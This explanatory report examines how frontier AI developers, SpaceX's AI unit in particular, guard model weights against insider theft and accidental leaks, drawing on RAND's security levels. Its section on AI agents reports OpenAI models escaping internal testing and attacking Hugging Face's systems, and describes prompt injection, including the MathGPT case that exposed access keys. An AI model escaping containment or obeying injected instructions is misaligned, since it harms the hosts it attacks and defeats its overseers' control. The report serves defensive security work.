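# Can frontier AI developers keep model weights secret from insiders and leaks? The case of SpaceX's AI unit

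## What model weights are and what keeping them secret involves

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a very long list of these numbers and a comparatively short program that multiplies and adds them to turn a user's text into a reply. During training, a cluster of specialised chips processes enormous quantities of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers so that the model predicts text better. Anyone who copies the final list has the model too.

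Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable of their time, mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to the models. Customers send questions to the developer's servers and receive only the answers. Outside hackers threaten this secrecy, and so do insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to the developer's systems or buildings, including contractors and partners' staff. Insiders may copy the weights out on purpose or expose them by mistake. It is hard for outsiders to see how well a company guards against its own people. They have to judge SpaceX's AI unit, the maker of Grok, mostly from public documents.

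The unit has had three names. Elon Musk founded it as xAI in March 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It became SpaceXAI in July 2026. On 4 October Musk agreed to a user's suggestion of SpaceXSI, according to KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, after President Trump had called for "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" in official documents. By the middle of that month the company's website and legal terms used the new name. A security policy issued by xAI and terms of service issued by SpaceXSI therefore come from the same developer.

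### Weights, code, data and know-how

A developer has other secrets besides its weights, and they leak in different ways. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American research organisation, compares them and also provides the common scale for rating a developer's defences. The architecture, the plan of how a model's parts connect, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many staff need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often come from the public web or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them.

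Know-how is even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that the techniques and design tricks that make models better are generally spread across source code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, rather than held in a single file that could be locked up. Some can pass to a rival through a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

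Weights differ from a developer's other secrets because they are one huge digital object that nobody can memorise. An engineer who resigns takes some know-how along whatever the security team does, but the weights stay behind unless somebody copies them. Staff use the weights constantly, but most of that use does not require reading the whole file. These properties make weights easier to protect than the architecture or the data, which is partly why RAND chose to concentrate on them. Weights are also the thing most worth stealing, since the computing power, data and know-how have already gone into them.

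A copy of the weights works without the developer's consent because the file is only data. An ordinary weights file has no licence check and doesn't need to contact the developer's servers. According to RAND, a thief also needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. It also cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are old, but they show how much less it costs to run a model than to train one.

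Hardware requirements limit who can use a stolen copy. According to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (the chips that run AI models) for Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights anyone may download. A laptop can't run a model that size, but a competitor, a government, or a criminal group able to rent the machines could.

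### How big the file is

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter and two terabytes at two bytes. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each reduces the file to 500 gigabytes and makes the model cheaper to run.

*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's documentation page for its model of the same name, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights in a four-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the formula gives 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Part of the difference comes from the scaling factors that such formats store with each small block of numbers. The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1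 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, so it should be slightly larger in the same format.

Makers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, so outsiders have to guess how large a model's weight files are. In 2024, RAND assumed that the weights of frontier models took up terabytes and expected them to grow. It considered this size an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice or block. The advantage is limited, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a couple of terabytes and a thief with access to a fast network link can shorten the transfer.

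The greater difficulty is that the file has to be available for use. RAND lists five settings where a developer must protect it: training, research on the finished model, the company's internal use, the public service that customers use, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Each may involve separate copies and separate people, and the weights can be stolen or leaked from one badly guarded copy even if all the others are secure.

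### Four losses that get called a leak

Press reports of a "leak" at an AI company can concern quite different events, and only one of them hands over the model.

The case described so far is *copied weights*, where the recipient can run the model, alter it and pass it on without the developer's involvement.

*Leaked access keys* are strings of characters that identify a customer or an employee to a computer system. Somebody who finds a key to the developer's public service can query the model at the key owner's expense until the developer cancels the key, but the weights stay on the servers. A key to the internal storage that holds the weights could let someone copy them, and RAND includes the exploitation of exposed credentials among its routes to weight theft. A report of a leaked key is therefore weak evidence that the weights were at risk unless it names the system the key opens.

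*Leaked company data* covers customers' conversations, staff records, internal documents and source code. A leak may seriously harm the people concerned, and internal documents can help a thief work out how to steal the weights later. But nobody can run Grok from this data, because it doesn't include the weights.

*Distillation* means training one model on another model's outputs. The imitator asks the original model many questions and trains on the answers, producing a different model, with its own weights, that has some of the original's abilities. Musk testified in April 2026, in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models in this way to develop Grok, which required no copy of OpenAI's weights. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks because it covers mimicry of a model as well as theft, and a developer may mind the commercial damage just as much.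 However, the defences against distillation and theft have little in common. Stopping distillation requires monitoring what customers ask, and two-person approvals and locked server rooms don't help with that.

### The five security levels

Defences that stop an amateur may barely delay an intelligence agency, so RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the most capable kind of attacker that the defences at each level could probably stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 methods of attack. They then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and used these estimates to assign protective measures to each level.

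| Level | What it should stop | Where insiders stand |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks sprayed across the internet | Outside its scope |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers making a moderate effort | Outside its scope, though RAND counts them among the biggest remaining risks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insiders enter here |
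| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Adds occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the handful of most capable states | Adds supervised physical access for everyone |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

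For insider risk, the important distinction is between SL2 and SL3. A company can have strong passwords, encrypted disks, guarded data centres and outside security reviews, meet SL2 in full, and still have made no serious provision for an employee who steals the model. At SL3, RAND starts to assume that the attacker may already be inside the company. From that level up, RAND recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and using software that lets staff work with the model without being able to copy it.

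SL3 is a rather mixed category, though. RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, but it concedes that the measures overlap only partly. A developer might therefore be well prepared for a ransomware gang but badly prepared for its own engineers, and a claim of "SL3" alone would not show the difference. The level also covers only some insiders, such as an employee acting alone out of greed or resentment. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, or planted through the hiring process, has a state's resources behind them and is better thought of as an SL4 or SL5 problem.

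Accidents fit the scale awkwardly because it ranks attackers. The precautions against accidents mostly appear at its lower levels. SL1 includes keeping sensitive data inside the company, and SL2 adds tracking every copy of the weights and training staff on configuration errors. A developer that exposes its weights through a misconfigured storage folder has failed at a fairly basic precaution.

RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance and stated that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that announces a level is reporting a judgement. The experts interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The interviewees generally agreed that insiders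 were a significant danger, but only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats, so the part of the scale that deals with insiders had little specialist input.

### What a leak costs, and for how long

The plainest cost is the investment. A competitor with the weights skips the expense of training and can study the result at leisure.

Developers filter requests and monitor for abuse on their own servers, so these safeguards don't apply to a leaked copy of the weights run elsewhere. Models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a leaked copy retains that training, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

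A developer can cancel a key or close an account, but it cannot delete leaked weights from strangers' hard drives. RAND counted at least one model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly while among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

It is less clear how much of this damage lasts, because rivals catch up anyway. Secret weights lose most of their commercial value once a model with open weights, which developers publish for download, performs as well. The time this takes is a rough measure of how long secrecy remains valuable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by taking the best open models' scores on a common index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro,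 matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases had lagged by 71 to 130 days.

Three months is probably towards the short end. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. If developers tune their models to the public tests, even unintentionally, the private tests measure the gap better. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they had not released. In that case, a leak of unreleased weights would give away more than three months. But a developer whose best model scores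 below the leaders has a shorter lead to lose, and possibly none.

For commercial reasons alone, a developer needs to keep a given set of weights secret for roughly a few months to a year, which is far easier than keeping them secret permanently. But a model's dangerous abilities, such as breaking into other people's computers, remain dangerous after its commercial lead is gone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an example from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model and so presumably some months behind the best closed ones, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

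Anyone can already download GLM 5.3, so locking up an older closed model with the same skill and no others would deny attackers nothing. RAND accepts this, saying that individual copies of a published model are no longer worth securing. The reply is strongest where a secret model can do something harmful that no open model can yet do, and an average over general benchmarks is a poor guide to how soon open models will match any one ability. Before relaxing protection of old weights because the market had moved on, a developer would need to check that open models had caught up on each ability.

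## Working out who could leak the weights

Before judging any safeguard, an assessor needs to know where the weights are and who can reach them. The assessor might be the developer's own security team or an outsider with access to its records. Either would start by tracing the weights from the first day of training to their deletion, noting every place where a person or program saves a copy.

Training alone creates many copies of the weights. A crash could destroy weeks of work, so training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights so far. A run that saved one every six hours for 90 days would produce 360. If nobody deleted them, those from the final weeks would be worth stealing, because a late checkpoint is nearly as capable as the finished model.

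The public service adds more copies of the weights, because each group of chips that serves customers has to hold the whole model in memory. At 64 accelerators per copy, a service running Kimi K3 on 6,400 accelerators could hold about a hundred copies in memory, plus any on the disks that the machines load from.

An inventory might start like this:

| Where a copy is | Who can usually reach it | What is easy to miss |
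|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Training engineers, cluster administrators | Checkpoints that stay on disk after the run |
| Research storage | Researchers who test or modify the model | A "temporary" copy for one experiment |
| Inference servers, which answer users | Operations staff, the software accounts that load the model | Disks in retired machines |
| Backups | Storage administrators, the backup supplier | Old copies with out-of-date permissions |
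| Laptops and portable drives | The owner, and anyone who borrows or steals the device | The whole copy, since no central system lists it |
| Partners' machines | The partner's staff and contractors, data-centre technicians | The partner's own backups |

RAND treats extra, badly guarded copies as a separate attack route, and its examples come from organisations that had protected the main copy better. A thief stole a laptop containing records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment, separate from its live service.

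Listing the people who could leak the weights takes more work than listing the places where the weights are kept. A company's official access list names those who are supposed to read the weights, but an administrator may be able to add themselves to it, and a technician can pull a disk out of a machine. Some of RAND's interviewees described "break glass" access, which lets a few people, in the legal department for instance, reach all the encryption keys in an emergency. RAND was particularly worried about this access because it bypasses the other defences and some of the people who hold it aren't very technical.

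For each person, the assessor also has to record whether they can read the weights file or only send questions to the model. The interviewees disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Whichever view is right, it is a problem if a developer doesn't know how many people have access.

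Finally, the assessor should check the list for omissions. Searching the storage systems for very large files, or for files that match the known weights, will turn up unreported copies, and access logs will show accounts missing from the list.

### Thirty-eight routes and five classes of attacker

The next step is to work out how each person or place on the inventory might lead to a stolen copy of the weights. RAND's 38 attack routes fall into nine categories.

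| Category | Routes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using software flaws to make a developer's computer obey an intruder |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff out of passwords, guessing them, finding exposed ones, or using one login to gain another |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the encryption or permission system itself |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Wrong settings, forgotten copies, neglected ways of logging in |
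| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in AI software, prompts that trigger code, distillation, working out weights from a model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, stray electrical signals, reaching machines kept off the internet |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted USB device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised suppliers of equipment, code or services |
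| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure on the company, access that its leaders approve |

Most of these routes are familiar from ordinary computer crime. To include a route, the researchers wanted evidence that someone had used it successfully or, failing that, expert testimony that it happened in secret or soon would. Insiders don't have a category of their own, so an assessor who read only the last row of the table would miss most of the insider problem. A bribed engineer belongs under human intelligence, one who leaves a storage folder open under bypassed defences, and one who plants a device under physical access.

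The five attacker classes correspond to the five security levels, and each class includes the abilities of those below it. The classes describe operations more than organisations, so the same intelligence agency can appear in the fourth class for attacks it can mount more than 100 times a year and in the fifth for its few top priorities. RAND combined funding, skill, staff numbers and existing access into a single scale. Insiders fit this scale poorly because a junior engineer with no budget and no hacking skill may already have the access that a criminal gang would spend months trying to get.

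### How far to trust the ratings

RAND used expert judgement to rate how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers asked the experts they interviewed for scores, invited corrections to the provisional results, and then held workshops where the experts could debate each other. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. The researchers overruled experts who called something infeasible when there were known cases of it.

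Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. The operation counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The scores therefore don't give the probability that a particular developer will lose its weights. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt had a 5% chance and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

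The scores are also hard to apply to insiders, because the third class groups employees with criminal gangs and each score represents whichever member is best at that attack. A high score might therefore reflect a hacking gang's abilities rather than a disgruntled researcher's. The experts also disagreed most about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence (which covers bribed and planted staff). They agreed much more on ordinary hacking and on the weaker attackers.

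The ratings still help a developer decide what to look at first. For example, eight of the routes were rated likely infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for at least one of the top two, so a developer worried mainly about its own staff acting alone can leave those until later. But the ratings date from 2024, and they can't show that a developer is safe from its staff.

### Why an insider might do it

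Insiders leak for different reasons, and a safeguard or a threat of punishment that stops one of them may mean nothing to another.

Some insiders leave for a competitor, as xAI alleges of Xuechen Li, or build a rival business on the side, as prosecutors said of Google's Linwei Ding. They mostly want to do well in their next job. Stolen weights are hard to use there, because the new employer would have to run another company's model and colleagues would probably notice. Code and documents are easier to absorb quietly. The threat of legal action also deters job-changers more than other insiders, since they have a career to lose and a known new employer whom the old one can sue. They would notice if the company reviewed what departing staff had downloaded. The review has to cover the weeks or months before a resignation, because somebody who plans ahead will copy the files before resigning.

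An idealist who thinks the model belongs to everyone could leak the weights with a single upload, without needing a buyer or another employer. Lawsuits and prosecution deter this person only if they expect to be identified and mind the consequences, and some people have accepted prison for lesser causes. A hidden mark that shows whose copy leaked would worry an idealist who hopes to stay anonymous, but not one who plans to go public. The more dependable safeguards prevent anyone from copying the weights alone, for instance by requiring a colleague's approval. An idealist might find a like-minded colleague, but would have to risk asking.

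Paid or coerced agents can draw on someone else's resources. RAND points out that recruiters don't need to admit whom they work for and can fit their story to the target's beliefs. They might tell an employee who wants more openness that the weights will be made public, or tell one who fears AI that handing them over will slow the technology. An apparent idealist may therefore be working for a foreign state without knowing it. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, was open to recruitment because she opposed American policy in Central America.

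Recruiters can also create their own leverage by asking an employee for a small favour, such as copying one harmless file, and then threatening to report it unless the employee continues. The threat of harsh punishment can make this blackmail more effective, so employees need a way to own up early without losing everything. Prosecution may also do little to deter someone whose family is being threatened, or an agent who plans to leave the country. Background checks help against some of these people, but states can train candidates for years before they apply.

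Threats meant to deter thieves don't work on careless employees, who don't think they are leaking anything. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no bad intent. Of more than 20,000 data breaches in US government records, over 11% involved an organisation disclosing information by accident. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, the size of many copies of a frontier model, because an access token gave permission to more files than its maker intended. The data included passwords and over 30,000 internal messages.

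According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8000 times*, human error also exposed the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and people copied it more than 8,000 times on GitHub, a code-sharing site, despite mass takedown requests. The measures that work against accidents are mostly routine: storage that is private by default, temporary copies that delete themselves, and automatic searches for misplaced files. Severe punishment for mistakes could do harm by encouraging people to hide them while there is still time to limit the damage.

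### AI agents with staff-like access

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent fixing a fault in a training cluster may need the same access keys as an engineer doing the same job. If so, it belongs on the inventory for the same reason the engineer does.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere what the field should work on. Detailed rules for what agents may do came third in importance. Working out how an AI system might attack the computers that host it came fifth in value for money. Three contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and a fourth co-founded a firm that sells tools for monitoring agents. All four therefore have a commercial interest in these conclusions.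 They disclosed it, and independent reviewers checked for its influence.

An agent can leak weights in several ways. A human insider could tell it to copy the files, so the log would show the agent's name. An outsider could hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. RAND describes a simple early case in MathGPT, an application that used a language model to turn users' questions into program code. An attacker worded a question so that the application ran code revealing its environment variables, where programs often store access keys.

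An agent might also break out of its limits without any attacker. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped internal testing and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The incident came to light in July 2026.

The inventory entry for an agent should therefore name everyone who can instruct it, which may be many more people than expected. If an agent can read both the weights and incoming email, anyone who can send an email has some chance of influencing it. Giving those two kinds of access to separate agents removes that route. Each agent also needs its own identity in the logs, because if it uses an engineer's login, it is very hard to tell later which of them copied a file.

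Legal threats do little to deter AI agents, which have no salary or liberty to lose. A person who misuses an agent can be prosecuted, but if the agent went wrong on its own, nobody has committed theft. Developers therefore have to rely almost entirely on technical limits.

### Three leaks and how they spread

Actual leaks of weights offer a check on all this, although the best-known cases are few and fairly old.

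The earliest leak hit Anlatan, the small American company behind NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating images. On 6 October 2022, three days after the image generator launched, a data breach exposed the company's software. In a takedown notice to GitHub that November, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing, for the second time, "our model and development code", though some accounts of the breach mention only source code. The original was in a private repository that this user was not authorised to access. Anlatan did not say who first took the files, or whether the thief had used an employee's login.

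The notice listed 23 further copies of the offending page under other accounts. The page linked to the leaked software, so removing it from GitHub would not have removed the files from wherever they were stored. Nearly eight weeks after the breach, the company was still trying to get copies of the links taken down.

Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models, leaked in a different way. Meta announced it in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that on 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a torrent (a link for downloading a file directly from other users' computers) on the message board 4chan. Download instructions soon appeared on GitHub. CyberScoop found that someone had asked Meta to add the torrent link to the project's official page.

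Any approved researcher could have leaked the weights, and the public reports don't identify which one did. Meta sent takedown notices but never regained control of the weights. By June the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) was asking the company how it had responded to the model's "unrestrained availability".

The third leak came through a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that it behaved like one of Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and said the file was a compressed and watermarked version of an older model. Other users had already copied it, and Mensch did not seriously try to have it removed. RAND was less sure about counting this leak than Meta's,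 perhaps because Mensch had described the model as old.

In two of the three cases, Meta's and Mistral's, the developer had given the complete file to people outside the company, so nobody had to defeat the developer's own security. An assessor therefore has good reason to spend time on the last row of the inventory. The cases are weaker evidence about the models that developers guard most closely today, because Meta's research programme gave out the weights on purpose and Anlatan was never a frontier developer. None of the three is known to have started with an employee of the developer, though that remains possible for NovelAI.

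### No confirmed theft from a leading closed model

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights, which its developer keeps to itself, appears to have been publicly confirmed. The nearest recent case concerns a different kind of secret. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an encrypted recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September. Prosecutors allege that an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 hid it two days earlier. He had no authority to enter the room, but security cameras had filmed him near it on several dates.

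ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reported that the engineer had lost his job. He is charged with intercepting conversations, and no court has yet decided whether he did it. A recorder in a meeting room could pick up research plans and commercial strategy, but not terabytes of weights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach. The engineer's ordinary building access seems to have been enough to get him near a room that was off limits to him.

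The lack of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place and the company may not notice. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A state or competitor that stole weights would have good reason to use them secretly, and the victim may also keep quiet to avoid alarming investors and customers. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked better sharing of security incidents second in importance, which suggests that companies don't yet tell each other enough about them, let alone the public.

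The absence of reported thefts may be only weak evidence that none has happened. If, to use invented numbers, there were an even chance that someone had stolen a leading closed model, and one such theft in five became public, hearing of no theft would lower the probability only from 50% to about 44%.

The calculation is very different for an idealist, who would leak the model in order to publish it, so almost everybody would hear about it. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has released a leading closed model to the public, but poor evidence that no spy has copied one.

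## Limiting what one employee can do alone

An insider who can open the weights file, copy it and take the copy away alone can leak the model, whatever their motive. Insider controls try to make at least one of those steps impossible to do alone, or to ensure that someone notices it. RAND recommends few of these controls below SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, and stricter ones above it.

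| Control | Up to SL2 | Added at SL3 | Added at SL4 or SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read access | Relevant staff only, which can mean a whole development team | Caps of 100, 50 and 20 people for different kinds of access | No emergency route to lost encryption keys (SL5) |
| Interfaces | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops | Tools that let staff use the weights but make copying hard | Purpose-built hardware at every outside connection (SL4) |
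| Second person | None listed | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | A 24-hour wait before such changes (SL4); nobody works alone (SL5) |
| Workstations | Encrypted disks, prompt updates | Block on unapproved USB devices | Only approved programs run (SL4) |
| Vetting | None listed | Background checks for all, and screening every six months for people with access | Integrity tests and closer monitoring (SL4) |
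| Logs | A record of every access, which nobody can edit | Regular review by people and software | Hardware that prevents editing (SL4) |
| Departures | Frequent removal of unneeded permissions | Permissions lapse unless renewed | None listed |

### Fewer people with read access

Read access is permission to open the weights file itself. People don't need it to ask the model questions. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights, in an environment that limits how much data can leave. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies.

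These caps stop leaks by everyone outside the groups, and a hacker who takes over a salesperson's account gets no access to the weights. They fail if administrators or emergency key-holders can reach the weights without appearing on the list. They also tend to weaken over time because people keep permissions they no longer need, such as a researcher who gets access for a week's experiment and still has it a year later. RAND therefore recommends that every permission expire unless the holder renews it.

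Employees who keep their access to the weights become more attractive targets for bribery, since bribing anyone else no longer works. A developer that cuts its access list from 1,000 people to 50 therefore has good reason to spend more on protecting and checking each of the 50.

### Using a model without being able to copy it

At SL3, RAND would have researchers work through interfaces that make copying difficult, and it describes three designs.

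One design hides the weights and gives researchers only functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, a researcher sends text and gets text back. Training the model further takes two more functions. The first accepts an input and returns the output of the model's final layer. The second accepts gradients, which are values used to work out how to adjust the weights, and passes them back through the model.

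A function that looks harmless can still give the weights away. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight by its position in the file. One call reveals almost nothing, but a script that repeats the call for every position copies the whole model. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply arbitrary loss functions (formulas that score a model's errors), because an engineer could write one whose scores reveal the weights. Reviewers therefore have to consider what somebody could extract through millions of calls.

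Another design lets researchers run any code but caps how much data can leave. The remaining option is an isolated room where engineers can do anything with the weights, on computers with no network connection and no working USB ports. Guards check that nobody carries a storage device in or out. This option gives researchers the most freedom, but it is expensive and hard to provide for many people, and it fails if someone smuggles in a small enough device.

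Adopting any of these designs means rebuilding tools that researchers already use. RAND found that many existing workflows gave full access to the weights and met none of its conditions. These included the use of popular software for debugging and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

For SL5, RAND recommends keeping the weights in tamper-resistant hardware that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Two years later, experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked building such a device eighth in importance among the field's priorities.

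### The two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, a sensitive action goes ahead only if a second authorised person approves it. The obvious use is to control copying of the model weights. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each full copy, even for a routine purpose like setting up a new data centre.

The rule also has to cover code, because an engineer who can't read the weights might be able to alter a program that can. RAND recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code. Engineers can bypass this approval if the software has a "force submit" button or lets them edit the files directly. The 24-hour wait at SL4 prevents an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing a change from one and approving it from another while everyone is asleep.

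A simple calculation shows why developers might combine the two-person rule with a short access list. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate of leaking. Suppose that each of *n* people with access has the same chance *p* of being willing to leak the weights in a given year, and that one person's decision has no bearing on another's. The chance that nobody is willing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a leak takes two willing people, the chance of exactly one has to come off as well, which leaves 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. With *p* at 0.1%, the yearly results are:

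| People with access | One willing person is enough | Two willing people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

Cutting the list from 1,000 people to 50 reduces the risk about thirteenfold, and adding the two-person rule then reduces it by another factor of about 40. With 1,000 people, the same rule leaves more than a third of the risk, because a group that large has a fair chance of including two willing people. For small groups the two-person risk is roughly (*np*)²/2, so halving the group divides it by about four.

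The model overstates the risk in one respect, because two willing people would still have to find each other, and asking the wrong colleague is dangerous. It understates the risk in most other respects. It treats the 950 people who lost access as harmless, though some may know a way around the controls, and it assumes that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's.

### Why two colleagues are seldom independent

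People who work together react to the same events. Suppose a bitter dispute, for example over a military contract, occurs one year in a hundred and raises each person's chance of being willing to 5% that year. The chance that at least two of 50 people are willing would then be about 72%. Averaged over all years, this adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to the yearly risk, six times the original 0.12%.

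The second person doesn't have to knowingly help, either. Most requests to use the weights are legitimate, so approvers get used to saying yes. If they approved one request in ten without checking it, a lone insider who tried once a year would sometimes succeed, and the yearly risk would rise from 0.12% to about 0.6%. An insider who can choose the approver will improve those odds by picking a friend, a new recruit or someone about to go home. Even a careful approver can be deceived, because a thief who works on the model can give a real experiment as the reason for the request. Having the system choose approvers at random would reduce favouritism but wouldn't help them detect a false reason.

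A chief executive who wanted a copy of the weights could also pressure two subordinates to approve it. At SL4, RAND recommends telling staff how to report suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI if a senior official is involved.

One person may also be able to give both approvals, with a colleague's unlocked laptop and security key or with administrator access to the approval software. How well the rule works therefore depends on the controls on workstations and administrators.

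### Hardened workstations

A hardened workstation is an employee's computer that the company has locked down, for example by blocking unapproved programs and USB devices. This mainly stops outsiders from secretly using an honest employee's access. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass. It began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years.

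Locking down computers also removes some easy options for a dishonest employee, such as plugging in a portable drive. It does much less to stop an engineer who moves files with the approved tools the job requires. The strictest lockdown is hard to achieve at an AI company because popular machine-learning software depends on so many other pieces of software that RAND doubted the software would pass a strict review. A developer would have to secure all of those pieces or write its own replacement.

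### Vetting

Background checks can reveal a false identity, an invented career or a conviction for theft. Repeated screening has a better chance of catching somebody whose circumstances changed after joining. At SL4, RAND would go further and model the programme for people with direct access on the one the US Department of Defense uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons.

The evidence that screening can predict who will leak is weak. RAND acknowledges that the predictive reliability of integrity tests is unclear, though some forms seem to deter misconduct. It also cites a Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data out. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That supports training staff to report such behaviour, but the figure doesn't show how often colleagues notice similar behaviour in people who steal nothing.

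False alarms are unavoidable when leakers are rare. A screening test that caught 90% of future leakers and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would be remarkably accurate for a test of this kind. Yet among 1,000 employees, one of whom will leak, it would flag about 50 innocent people, and any one flagged employee would have less than a 2% chance of being the leaker. A flag might justify a closer look but would be a poor reason to dismiss someone.

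Private companies also lack the intelligence files that governments use to vet people for secret work. *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as one area where government and companies need to cooperate.

### Access logs

A log of which account used the weights, and when, helps investigators identify a leaker. The risk of being identified also deters people who have something to lose, so RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights.

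Logs fail in several ordinary ways. An entry identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. An administrator who can edit the log can remove the evidence, which is why RAND prefers logs that allow new entries but no changes to existing ones. Theft can also look like normal work, since a researcher may need to copy a checkpoint to another server for a project. If nobody reviews the log until the weights appear online, it can help punish the leaker but not recover the weights.

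### Removing access when someone leaves

When an employee leaves, the company has to quickly close all their accounts, collect their devices and replace every shared password or access key they knew. Keys that programs use are easy to forget. An engineer who set up an automated job or an AI agent may know a key that keeps working long after their own login is closed.

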